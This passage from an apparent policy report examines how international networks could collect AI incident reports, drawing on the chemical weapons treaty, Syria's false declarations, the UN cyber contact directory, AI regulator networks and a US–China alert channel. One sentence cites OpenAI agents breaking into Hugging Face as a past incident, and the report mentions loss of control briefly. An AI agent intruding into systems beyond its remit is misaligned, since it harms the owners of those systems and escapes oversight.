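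Many of these discrepancies probably have ordinary explanations, such as a shipment that left in December and arrived in January, or an importer who did not know that the product contained a listed chemical. With 89 states involved, the problem can't be mainly one of the poorest countries. The discrepancies do show that a declaration submitted on time can be unreliable.

States declare transfers of the most dangerous chemicals much more consistently. In 2023, both the sending and receiving states declared 28 of the 29 such transfers. There were few transfers, and the treaty requires advance notice, so officials on both sides knew to expect them. Two offices may therefore agree on a handful of serious events even if their routine figures are badly inconsistent. This is mildly encouraging for an AI network that asks for reports only on serious incidents.

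Inspections in 2024 revealed other mistakes in declarations, most of which would otherwise have gone undetected. The OPCW inspected 200 of the 5,072 industrial sites open to inspection that year. It found no case that raised doubts about compliance, but after 108 inspections it recommended adding information to the declaration. On three occasions, inspectors travelled to a plant because of an incorrect declaration and found that it was not subject to inspection.

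States' descriptions of their own laws contain errors too. Some parties have reported less complete legislation than in earlier years, and a few corrected this after the OPCW asked what had changed. Most likely, a new official could not find what a predecessor had sent. Some states still tell the OPCW that they lack a full overview of their own laws on the subject, partly because ministries do not inform the National Authority when they make changes. An online form introduced in 2020 shows officials their state's earlier answers, which makes such contradictions easier to spot. This modest, cheap improvement would suit an AI network with high staff turnover.

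### Syria's declarations

All of these mistakes could be innocent, but Syria's were not. Syria agreed to join the treaty in 2013 under Russian and American pressure and to avert air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). It declared 27 production facilities and a stockpile of chemicals, and the OPCW verified that all of them were destroyed. Koblentz's *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) points out that President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons after the declared stockpile was gone.

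From 2014, OPCW specialists questioned gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's declaration. Under this pressure, Assad's government amended it 20 times. The additions included a production facility, four research and development facilities, and work on six chemical warfare agents. The specialists raised 26 issues and had resolved only seven when Assad fell in December 2024.

In 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the chemical weapons it still had. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the parties suspended its right to vote and to hold office in the organisation. This penalty was more than most governments with health focal points have faced, but Syria still did not disclose the rest of its programme.

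Syria's new authorities let inspectors in. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that more than 100 locations beyond the 26 Syria had declared may have been involved in the programme. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. Syria amended its declaration again on 15 June, and the Executive Council restored its rights on 9 July. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*, 19 of 26 issues were still open at the end of June, but the council took the government's cooperation into account.

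Syria's problem has since become partly a lack of means. The OPCW lists equipment, expertise and training that the country needs to reach the sites safely and destroy what is there. The army has also had to investigate how 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site that the government had already reported to the OPCW. Abdulghany writes that the OPCW estimates its work in Syria will need an extra €12.3 million in 2027, and Koblentz warns that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Equipment and training could help the present government, though they would have done little to make Assad's government tell the truth.

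For most of this time Syria would have passed a simple checklist, because it had a National Authority and had filed well over a hundred monthly reports on the destruction of its programme. Sampling, interviews and documents revealed the concealment, much of it only after a change of government. An AI body that relied on national reports alone would have little chance of catching a state determined to hide an incident.

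### How far the comparison holds for AI

Chemical plants are much easier to track than AI incidents. A plant stays in one place, usually for decades, and the authority can declare it on a known date and show it to an inspector. The OPCW has a list of 5,502 declarable facilities, but no one has a comparable list of AI incidents to check a country's reports against. The nearest equivalent to a plant would be a data centre, but it may be in another country, and inspecting it would reveal little about the harm.

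Domestic law would also achieve less for AI than it does for chemical weapons. Once a state has passed the legislation that Article VII requires, its National Authority can demand records from a factory on its territory. Some low-capacity states could spend years passing an equally good AI law and gain powers over a hospital that uses an AI system but not over the system's foreign provider.

The CWC's heaviest duties also fall on states that are better able to carry them out. Only 80 of the 193 parties have declared industrial facilities. A state with no chemical industry has little to report beyond some imports, so a weak authority there does limited damage to the network. AI incidents, however, can occur in states with no AI industry, because people there can use the same models as everyone else. An AI incident reporting network would therefore depend on its weakest offices for information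 that the OPCW seldom needs from its weakest national authorities.

This difference could make the CWC's legislative record too pessimistic a guide to AI reporting laws. A parliament in a country without a chemical plant understandably gives chemical weapons low priority. It might act sooner on AI if voters had already lost money to deepfake scams or been wrongly refused a benefit. An AI reporting duty could also be a much simpler law, perhaps a short amendment that names an office and lets it send reports abroad, without rewriting the criminal code or licensing laboratories. But elections and staff changes would hinder this law too, and foreign AI companies might lobby against it harder than anyone has lobbied against CWC legislation.

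The record more firmly supports expecting a long gap between naming an office and giving it powers, as with the health focal points. Until a national AI authority has the right to demand reports, an existing contact who answers messages might be more useful to it than a draft statute.

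## Contact networks that exist for cyber and AI incidents

Governments already have a worldwide list of contacts who are supposed to answer messages about computer attacks. Two smaller networks deal with AI directly, one for health regulators and one for government institutes that test advanced models. All three rely on voluntary cooperation, so they give some idea of what a network of AI focal points could do without a treaty.

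### The UN's directory for cyber incidents

UN experts first mentioned national contacts for cyber crises in a 2013 report, and in 2015 they proposed a directory. States agreed to set one up in 2022 and settled the operating details in 2023, according to Dominioni's *Confidence-building measures* (2026). When the UN launched the directory on 9 May 2024, 92 states had named contacts. By October 2025 more than 120 had done so, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025), which left about 70 of the UN's 193 members outside the directory.

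A state can name diplomatic contacts, technical contacts or both. Bosnia and Herzegovina named both. Digital Watch's *Dedicated stakeholder session* (2024) records the country's announcement at a UN meeting in December 2024 that it had just joined the network. The diplomat who made the announcement was the diplomatic contact, and the technical contact worked at the Ministry of Security. After an attack, a technical contact might check whether a suspicious server is in the country. A diplomatic contact might ask another government for an explanation before anyone retaliates.

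States could already use the directory for some AI incidents. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a ministry, the ministry's government could have used the directory to ask its American counterparts for help. It would be less useful for the incident with the hospital's triage tool, because nobody attacked the hospital and a cyber response team may know nothing about sepsis. Joining the directory also doesn't oblige a state to report anything.

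### Who answered in December 2024

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs manages the directory and tests it every six months by emailing all the contacts and asking them to confirm receipt. An official from the office said in a briefing recorded in Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) that contacts have 48 hours to reply, but Dominioni gives the deadline as 24 hours.

The first test took place on 10 June 2024. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states* indicates that most states took part, but gives no reply rate. The official's briefing has much more detail on the second test, held on 10 December 2024. At that time, the directory listed 281 contacts from 112 states.

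| Result | Contacts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Replied within 48 hours | 179 | 64% |
| Replied late | 22 | 8% |
| Did not reply | 67 | 24% |
| Not accounted for in the briefing | 13 | 5% |

In 46 states every contact replied, in another 46 only some did, and in 20 none did. At least one contact replied in 92 of the 112 listed states (82%), a decent result for a seven-month-old directory. But those 92 states were fewer than half of the UN's members.

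The failures may also have clustered in particular states. States had two or three contacts on average. If every state had that many, and every contact was equally likely to reply, one would expect about five states to send no reply, but 20 sent none. Some states may have listed only one contact, which would explain part of the difference. Still, a second contact helps little if both people work in the same understaffed office, or if their government never told either of them about the job.

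The official did not say which states had failed to reply. The office sends a diplomatic note to the UN mission of any state whose contacts do not reply. The official stressed that the aim is to correct contact details rather than to censure anyone. The directory is password-protected, and the chair of the UN talks, Singapore's ambassador Burhan Gafoor, said that naming and shaming was against the directory's spirit.

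This discretion probably makes it easier for states to join, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the silent states were poor or whether the same ones fail every time. A donor that wanted to help would have to ask the UN or the states themselves.

The test was easy in some ways. Gafoor told delegations on 4 December that it would happen that month, though he kept the date secret, and the contacts only had to acknowledge an email. But the official apologised for holding it so close to the Christmas holidays, and asked states to save the sender's address in case the messages were going to junk mail. Some of the 67 contacts who did not reply may have been competent but missed the email because it was filtered as spam.

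These figures are two years old. Tests are scheduled every six months, so at least three more should have taken place since then, and the directory may work better or worse today.

### Contacts who answer but cannot act

A few days before the December test, Russia reported problems with the directory. Russia said its technical contact had begun sending notifications to the listed addresses and had found ten that did not work. It said another four technical contacts had too little authority in their own countries to respond.

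This is Russia's own account, and Russia didn't say how many contacts it had tried. The four contacts without powers are a different problem from the ten bad addresses. All four could have passed the UN's test, because confirming that an email has arrived takes no authority. Many health focal points had a similar problem before COVID-19. They could receive WHO's messages at any hour but needed permission to send a useful reply.

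Russia wanted states to agree on what a technical contact should be able to do and on standard templates for messages. The disarmament office shared an example template in March 2025. Dominioni writes that agreement on a standard template was still an open question when the talks ended that July. A template would help an official who has never sent such a message, but would not give that official any new powers.

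Some contacts may also not respond for political reasons. The sender may report that an attack came from computers in the recipient's country, which is unwelcome news even if it is accurate and the government was not involved. According to Dominioni, some states objected to any use of the directory for political assessments of other states' actions. An AI network would have a similar problem whenever a report reflected badly on a company the recipient's government wanted to protect.

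In the March 2025 simulation, officials received a fictional cyber incident and practised contacting one another and exchanging information about it, rather than just acknowledging a message. The UN held four three-hour online sessions, timed for different parts of the world, and each participant joined one. Each state could send up to two people, even if it had not yet joined the directory.

The organisers ran the exercise only in English, citing logistical and financial limits. This presumably made it least useful to the officials who would find it hardest to answer a real message in English. The exercise was mainly training, so attendance is weak evidence that a participant could have obtained the facts or permission needed in a real case.

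### What changed in 2026

The talks that created the directory ended in July 2025, and a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, took over in 2026, so the directory no longer depends on a temporary group. The forum holds a plenary every year and a review conference every five years, and has two thematic groups, one on building capacity, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. The final report of the earlier talks requires regular contact tests and simulations, but membership in the directory remains voluntary.

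Further changes may come slowly because the new forum works by consensus. Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital rights campaign group, warned that progress could suffer if states took consensus to mean unanimity. The thematic groups were due to meet from 7 December 2026. The EU wants to make the directory part of a UN platform for security and capacity building, but only as a complement to channels that already work, according to CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*.

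At the first plenary, in July 2026, the small state of Vanuatu listed the channels it has to operate at once: the directory, a round-the-clock network under the UN's cybercrime convention, direct links between cyber response teams, and regional arrangements (United Nations, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*). The same few officials often run all of them. Vanuatu supported the directory but asked for clear guidance on which channel serves which purpose.

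Australia also wanted the volume of requests to be proportionate and to take account of what smaller states can handle. A large country with a busy cyber agency could easily send more questions in a week than a small office can answer in a month. The small office would then look unresponsive even though its staff were working hard.

A network for AI incidents would add another channel for these officials to run. In a country like Vanuatu, the AI focal point might well be someone who already answers for cyber incidents. This would help in some ways, since that person would know how to handle an urgent message from abroad. But one resignation or a week's illness could leave the country unreachable through several networks at once, and this risk would be easy to miss because each network's directory would have its own entry for the country.

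Tonga's experience suggests that a state can get help without relying much on the UN directory. Its health system suffered a cyberattack in 2025. Tonga told the plenary that its existing relationships with partners had brought rapid assistance, followed by a joint public statement with Australia and New Zealand on who was responsible. Its cyber response team, set up in 2016, belongs to a Pacific network in which staff know one another. A year after the attack, Tonga was still working to make its directory entry complete and current.

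This case is encouraging for small states, but Tonga had every reason to ask for help because it was the victim of an outside attack. It might have been much slower to contact its neighbours if the disruption had come from an AI system that its own ministry had bought against advice.

Argentina told the same meeting that the directory's success would depend not only on contact tests but also on states having enough confidence to use it when needed. Israel said it looked forward to turning the directory into a responsive tool for crisis communication, which suggests that Israel did not yet see it as one.

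### What a contact test leaves out

Testing the contacts in a directory is worthwhile because their details may be out of date. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's institute for disarmament research, noted this problem in a study of earlier directories and advised secretariats to ask for updates regularly. Only a few secretariats tested how long contacts took to reply.

Reply rates can be much lower when the message asks for more than an acknowledgement. World Trade Organization members have enquiry points, offices that answer traders' questions about matters such as customs rules. In July 2024, UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) sent the enquiry points of 124 members a test email that appeared to come from an ordinary client, and only 48 (39%) replied (UNCTAD, 2026).

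The comparison with the cyber directory's 64% is loose. The enquiry points had to answer a question from a supposed client, whereas the cyber contacts had to confirm receipt of an official UN message, and their governments knew a test was coming. The cyber test was therefore easier, which is a good reason to distrust a high score on it. UNCTAD also found that shared mailboxes were more reliable than personal ones, partly because staff departures disrupt them less. An AI network could use shared mailboxes at almost no cost.

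The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs nuclear emergency exercises of increasing difficulty. The simplest ones test whether the warning points that states have named can receive a message and respond. In others, participants practise particular tasks, such as completing the reporting forms. Every few years, a full-scale exercise simulates a severe accident. WHO's yearly exercise in the Western Pacific also tests more than whether contacts receive messages.

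An AI network could combine these approaches. The table is an illustration, using the hospital's triage tool.

| Test | What the office must do | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| An unannounced message at night | Confirm receipt | The address works and someone is on duty |
| A question about which hospitals use a named product | Get an answer from the health ministry | The office can obtain facts from the rest of government |
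| A fictional cluster of deaths after an update | Decide whether to report, and draft the message | Staff can apply the criteria |
| The same deaths, in a project that the minister launched | Get clearance and send the report | The approval route works, at least in an exercise |

The last test would be the most informative and the hardest to arrange. A government could refuse to take part, or approve the fictional report within an hour because nothing was at stake. An office that is listed and answers tests may still fail to pass on an unwelcome report, and only a real case can fully establish whether it does. Reply rates should therefore appear beside a record of how many real messages the office sent and received, how long each took, and how many it held back while waiting for approval.

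### Two networks for AI

Of the two AI networks, the Global Regulatory Network is closer to an incident warning system. HealthAI, a Geneva-based non-profit, runs it for public bodies that regulate AI in health care, including some in low- and middle-income countries. Britain's medicines regulator announced in June 2025 that the United Kingdom was the first country to join. The regulator said members would share early safety warnings and monitor how AI tools perform in practice.

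This kind of warning system would suit the triage case well. A medicines or medical device regulator may already receive reports of harm from other products, and its staff would understand the danger of ranking a sepsis patient too low.

The network could warn members only about problems its regulators learn of, and it would not cover an AI failure in a bank or a power company. A plan to share warnings is weaker evidence that the network works than an actual warning would be. The most persuasive evidence would be a regulator telling the other members about a fault in a product that its own government had bought or promoted.

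The other network connects government institutes that study and test the most capable AI models. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

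Its founding mission statement named four areas of work: research, testing, common guidance, and the inclusion of countries at different levels of development. These did not include receiving or passing on incident reports. The rapid response network of such institutes proposed in Just Security would therefore need a new mandate, though it could build on existing contacts.

These contacts could be valuable after an incident. The institutes employ people who can examine a model, and some work with the companies that build the most advanced ones. They have also tested models together in several languages, including Swahili. Such tests might find a dangerous failure before it harms anyone, particularly in a language the developer had neglected. But finding faults in a laboratory is a different job from that of a reporting office, which has to learn of incidents such as a death in a provincial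 hospital.

Kenya was the network's only African founding member and the only one that was not a high-income economy. Membership gives its officials access to technical colleagues whom most low-capacity states would struggle to reach. However, Kenya still has no authority that must receive AI incident reports, and membership does not provide one. If a Kenyan hospital suspected a fault in its triage software, an official who attends the network's meetings might know whom to email in London or Washington. But the hospital would first have to find that official, and the network's mission statement does not oblige the recipient to investigate.

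## Ways to make reporting depend less on one weak authority

The Kenyan hospital would have a better chance of warning others if its report could reach them by more than one route. A rough calculation suggests how much a backup route could help and when it would not help at all.

### One route or several

The chance that a report gets through is the chance of success at each of the five steps, multiplied together, with each chance assuming the step before it succeeded. The values below are invented because nobody has measured them for AI incidents.

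| Step | Chance of success | Chance that the report gets through if this step never fails |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the event | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Word reaches the national authority | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| The authority recognises that it matters abroad | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| The authority is allowed and willing to report | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| The report arrives in time, and someone acts on it | 0.9 | 0.19 |

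With these values, the whole chain works about 17% of the time (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.17). Fixing the weakest step completely would raise this to only about 35%.

Suppose a backup route works 40% of the time, independently of the national one. The chance that both fail is about 0.83 × 0.6, or 0.50, so the report gets through by at least one route about half the time. A mediocre backup can therefore help more than perfecting any one step in the national office.

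The network also has several chances to receive a report of a fault that occurs in many countries. If the same model fails in ten countries, and each has an independent 17% chance of reporting the failure, the chance of at least one report is about 85%.

Both results depend heavily on failures being independent. If the backup route relies on the same doctor noticing the same problem, no number of extra routes can raise the total above 50%, because half the time the doctor has noticed nothing to report. Similarly, if the fault is so subtle that doctors notice it either in all ten countries or in none, the 85% falls to about 49%. Reports could also fail together because a vendor asks all its customers to keep complaints confidential, or because governments all fear losing the same investor.

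When an incident is purely local, the other nine countries don't make a report more likely. If a ministry misconfigures its own benefits software, the chance of a report stays at 17%. Other countries also have less need of the warning, so the main loss if the incident goes unreported is that nobody abroad offers to help.

Aviation provides some evidence for using several reporting routes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which reviews incident reporting in nine American industries, cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the reporting systems of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that had also come from other sources.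 An AI network is unlikely to reach 91%, because a wrong triage score is much harder to notice than a bird hitting an engine.

### Seven designs

Four of the designs below strengthen the official route, and the other three add a way around it.

| Design | What it mainly improves | Cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing cyber response team takes AI reports | Getting word to an office with someone on duty | Low | Staff may overlook failures that are not attacks |
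| Several states share a regional office | Recognising what matters abroad | Moderate, every year | It may still need each government's permission |
| The national office may notify without clearance | Permission to report | Little money, much political effort | A mistaken warning could hurt the country |
| Reports bring technical help or money | Noticing, judging and willingness | High | States may send poor reports to get aid |
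| Providers report to an international hub, which alerts affected states | A route that starts from the provider's records | High | Foreign companies decide what small states learn |
| The hub may use unofficial sources | A route around a silent government | Moderate | Rumours and uneven coverage |
| The law protects individuals who report | A route around a silent employer or official | Low to moderate | Anonymity is difficult in a small country |

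### Strengthening the official route

The cheapest way to get a working office is to use an existing one. The ITU already helps countries set up national cyber response teams, and Agarwal and Nene propose extending that support to AI incidents that are not security breaches. For telecommunications in India, they would give the task to the sector's regulator or its engineering centre, to avoid splitting responsibility further. They prefer a specialised technical body under some government oversight, arguing that a ministry may lack expertise and have conflicts of interest, while a private body may not seem neutral enough to hold sensitive data.

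The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, also recommends using existing institutional strength when responding to incidents. The recommendation appears in its slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*.

However, a cyber team's new mandate would have to explicitly cover failures that involve no attacker. Otherwise, the team might close the triage case as a hospital matter. In a small state, the mandate would also add work for officials who already run several international networks.

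Health reporting might suit the triage case better. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* suggests adding standard codes for AI to existing public health surveillance, which would need only modest changes. A doctor reporting harm to a patient could then tick a box if software was involved. This might help with noticing, the step with the lowest value in the calculation, because the form would prompt the doctor to consider the software. The suggestion comes from a closed meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the law held in London in December 2025. The report's ideas had notable support at the meeting, but not consensus.

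The Future Society also wants international institutions to fund regional bodies that manage incidents, as well as national ones. That money could pay for an office shared by, say, eight island states. With five analysts, the office could keep someone on call at night, which a one-person office cannot do for long. The analysts could also look for patterns across reports. Schwab and colleagues found that every reporting duty in their sample requires a single organisation to report on what lies within its own control. If eight countries each sent the office one doubtful case, its analysts could recognise a cluster that no country could see from its own case.

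Pooling would probably bring modest gains. If the regional office raised the chances of recognising an incident and of producing a timely, useful report to 0.95 each, the calculated total would rise only from 17% to 22%, because hospitals would still have to notice the problem and governments would still have to agree to report it. Pooling also adds a shared risk, since eight countries would stop reporting at once if the office lost its funding. There may also be few obvious hosts, because coordination on AI governance among countries of the Global South is underdeveloped, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026).

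Letting the national office notify without clearance would raise the calculated total slightly more, and would cost very little. If it raised the fourth step from 0.6 to 0.9, the total would reach 26%. The idea comes from health, where reviewers have asked for years that focal points be given more authority, with limited success. Ministers have a selfish reason to worry about this, but also a reasonable one, because a junior official who wrongly blames a product could cause a hospital to lose its supplier or start a dispute with another government.

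A narrower power might be easier to win. The office could send a short first warning on its own authority, giving the product, the version, the suspected harm and what remains unknown, while the ministry kept control of later statements. Alternatively, the warning could go out unless the ministry objected in writing within 24 hours. Most officials would be reluctant to sign an objection that might later appear in an inquiry. Neither version protects an analyst whose superior can end their career without a written record, so the real gain could be smaller than calculated.

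Technical help or money could make governments more willing to report. OPCW mentoring pairs offices when there is no incident to handle, but an AI hub could also send help when a report arrives, such as an analyst for two weeks or a lawyer to press the provider for its logs. The minister could then announce the help along with the failure. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its slides against assuming that reporting mandates can substitute for the ability to respond. This warning especially applies to a state with two analysts, where an official may see no point in reporting a problem that nobody will help to fix.

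Paying for each report would be a mistake, because it would reward states for sending many reports and penalise those with few incidents. The Future Society describes a similar risk in purely mandatory systems, where companies may file poor reports just to comply. Donors could instead give a yearly grant for keeping the office open, answering messages and recording how it handled each case. This would be harder to abuse, though donors would have to check the records.

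Companies and hospitals may also need incentives to report. Agarwal and Nene suggest protecting those who report in good faith from liability and giving them access to anonymised findings from the whole industry. A state could offer the legal protection without much money. The findings would be of little use in a country with only three reports, so a regional or international body would again help.

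### Adding other routes

A provider's report would be the most valuable backup, because it can draw on different evidence. A provider might notice from complaints in four countries that an update has gone wrong, even if no doctor in a fifth has suspected a problem. An international hub could then warn the authorities in all five.

The closest detailed proposal, *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), covers only the United States. It would have providers of the most advanced AI systems notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Before releasing a system, the provider would write a "national security case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system does not threaten national security. Anything that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. The agency could then investigate, help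 contain the damage and require all relevant providers to improve their safeguards.

This definition avoids the wait for confirmed harm that Gomez and colleagues criticise in existing laws. Ortega's scheme covers only extreme threats, so it would exclude the triage tool, but a medical version could work on the same principle. If the provider had claimed that its tool reliably ranks sepsis patients as urgent, nine wrong rankings at one hospital would weaken that claim, regardless of what caused the two deaths.

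No current law creates this route for most of the world. A hub would also need to know whom to alert. The Future Society reports that investigators often cannot establish which system was involved in an incident, how someone had modified it, or where else it is used. It recommends public registers of AI systems in high-stakes uses. Even the developer of an open-weight model may have no list of users. Contracts can also prevent a provider and a deployer from seeing each other's data.

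The Frontier Model Forum cautions in its slides against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Its members are the companies that would have to report, so some scepticism is warranted, but a small office would struggle to handle many half-understood alerts. Letting companies send a brief warning first and a fuller report later, as European law already does, would address most of this concern.

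A hub allowed to use unofficial sources would copy what WHO can do under Articles 9 and 10. It could read the local press, take reports from researchers and ask governments to confirm what it learned. People catch much that automated systems miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Some of those people may have been the services' own engineers, so the figure only indirectly supports listening to outsiders.

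The existing public databases would be a poor foundation for such a hub because they contain few incidents from Africa and, as Agarwal and Nene point out, rely heavily on a small group of contributors and a few Western newspapers. A hub that only collected from them would have better information about countries that need the hub less. To improve coverage of the other countries, it would have to pay people who read languages such as Hausa, Khmer or Quechua.

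Wei and Heim say the databases also lack support from industry and government, and contrast them with an American directory of dam incidents. That directory combines material from federal programmes, engineers, professional organisations and private collections. An AI hub could similarly ask medical associations and insurers for their records, which would cover some failures that journalists never hear about.

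Individuals can also report incidents when an employer or official would rather stay silent. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for people such as pilots, dispatchers, flight attendants and technicians. Wei and Heim also describe a study of an emergency department in which health workers' reports identified the most new incidents, though patients and their families also reported some. For an AI system used in a hospital, the equivalents might be a nurse, the hospital's technician and an engineer at the provider.

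Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems rarely manage both to teach safety lessons and to punish those responsible for incidents, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer information. They suggest a separate system for each purpose. A state with two analysts can hardly run both, which is a reason to let an international body collect the voluntary reports.

The Future Society proposes extending whistleblower protection to AI hazards and clarifying that non-disclosure agreements cannot stop anyone from reporting them to the authorities. This should help people inside the companies most. If a provincial hospital has only one technician, leaving the name off a report does not hide who sent it. The hub could accept reports through a professional association, or wait until a second hospital had complained, though that would delay its response. The hub could not stop the hospital from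 dismissing the technician.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States has proposed an AI incident alert system with China that would not depend on weak authorities, because it would involve only the two countries. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the proposal as a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He said the aim was more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*).

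The two governments agreed to a channel later that week, but their announcements named its subject differently. The White House referred to "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. China's State Council wrote of "AI incidents", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. By 17 November, the governments had not said publicly what would count, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

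Before the agreement, Karson and Koh made a more detailed proposal in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They recommended a voluntary channel between civilian agencies, which officials would also use for routine exchanges so that it still works in an emergency. It would carry technical facts about shared dangers, such as malfunctions, stolen models and loss of control, while other channels would handle attacks by one state on the other. They would keep the channel bilateral at first because the two countries lead in AI capabilities, and because fewer parties make coordination easier and bring fewer competing political agendas.

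Those reasons are sensible, since a channel with 190 members would be slower to set up and neither government would put anything sensitive into it. Small states would also benefit if the two powers contained a runaway system before it spread. But Karson and Koh define an incident as a discrete event that needs an urgent, large-scale response. The triage tool would almost certainly not qualify, and nothing in the public description obliges either government to tell a third country about a fault in its hospitals.

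Karson and Koh allow for other countries to join later, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists wider international cooperation among the questions the talks must address. George Chen, a consultant quoted by Sedensky, thought the mechanism could set a precedent for others. Small states might get more from a simpler commitment by each government to forward any alert that names a state's territory, or a product in use there, to that state.

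The history of such channels also shows that states with plenty of staff to answer a call do not always do so. Karson and Koh recall that China did not answer calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after the 1999 bombing of its embassy in Belgrade or after the 2001 collision between American and Chinese aircraft near Hainan.

### The sovereignty objection

Any route around the national office raises a serious objection. A government is responsible for its hospitals and answers to the people they treat. If hospitals and companies get used to sending reports to a hub abroad, the national office will receive fewer of them, its staff will get less practice at judging incidents, and a finance minister will have less reason to fund it. The country could end up depending permanently on a body it does not control.

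Some decisions would also be made abroad. A foreign company would judge whether a complaint from Malawi was worth reporting, and the hub's main funders would probably have the most influence over its definitions. Other governments might use the information against the state it came from, as happened to southern African countries after they reported Omicron. A government may therefore have reasons other than hiding a scandal to hesitate before letting a foreign body collect reports about its hospitals.

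The *Global Index on Responsible AI* argues that countries of the Global South should treat interoperability, the ability of national systems to work together, as "something to negotiate, not import". The Future Society also favours interoperability over uniformity, and urges governments to help write international definitions so that they suit domestic priorities. It recommends that like-minded states, including those of the Global South, agree on positions before major meetings. An AI network could follow this advice by agreeing only on a short common message and letting each state keep its own laws and choose its own office.

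But low-capacity states do not have this control now, which weakens the objection. Foreign providers decide whether to tell them anything, and usually have no duty to. Keeping a hub out would not give officials in Lilongwe access to the provider's logs. A minister can also invoke sovereignty to keep patients from learning that a new system has failed.

A hub that collects reports from small states and passes them to large ones without sending information back deserves suspicion. Karson and Koh want the channel between the United States and China to give neither side an asymmetric advantage, and smaller countries could fairly ask for the same. Whatever a provider told the hub about a fault in Malawi would then go to Malawi's authority at the same time. Two analysts with a list of affected versions can tell hospitals to switch the tool off without first proving what went wrong. They would also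 be better able to judge the next case themselves.

The affected state should be able to correct errors and add its own findings, but not block a warning to other countries. The hub might wait a day for the state's comments, or not wait at all if people were in immediate danger. When a report comes from an individual, such as a nurse who went to the hub because the ministry ignored her complaint, the hub should send the ministry the facts without anything that identifies her.

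Experience in health gives some reason to think that national offices can keep their role when there is a backup channel. WHO has been able to use unofficial sources since the current regulations took effect, yet focal points were the first to report a growing share of events in the network's early years. This does not show that the backup helped, because much else happened in those years, including a pandemic. But WHO also had to verify unofficial reports with governments, which kept the focal points involved. An AI hub could do the same by asking the national authority to check each report about its country, even when the provider could answer sooner.
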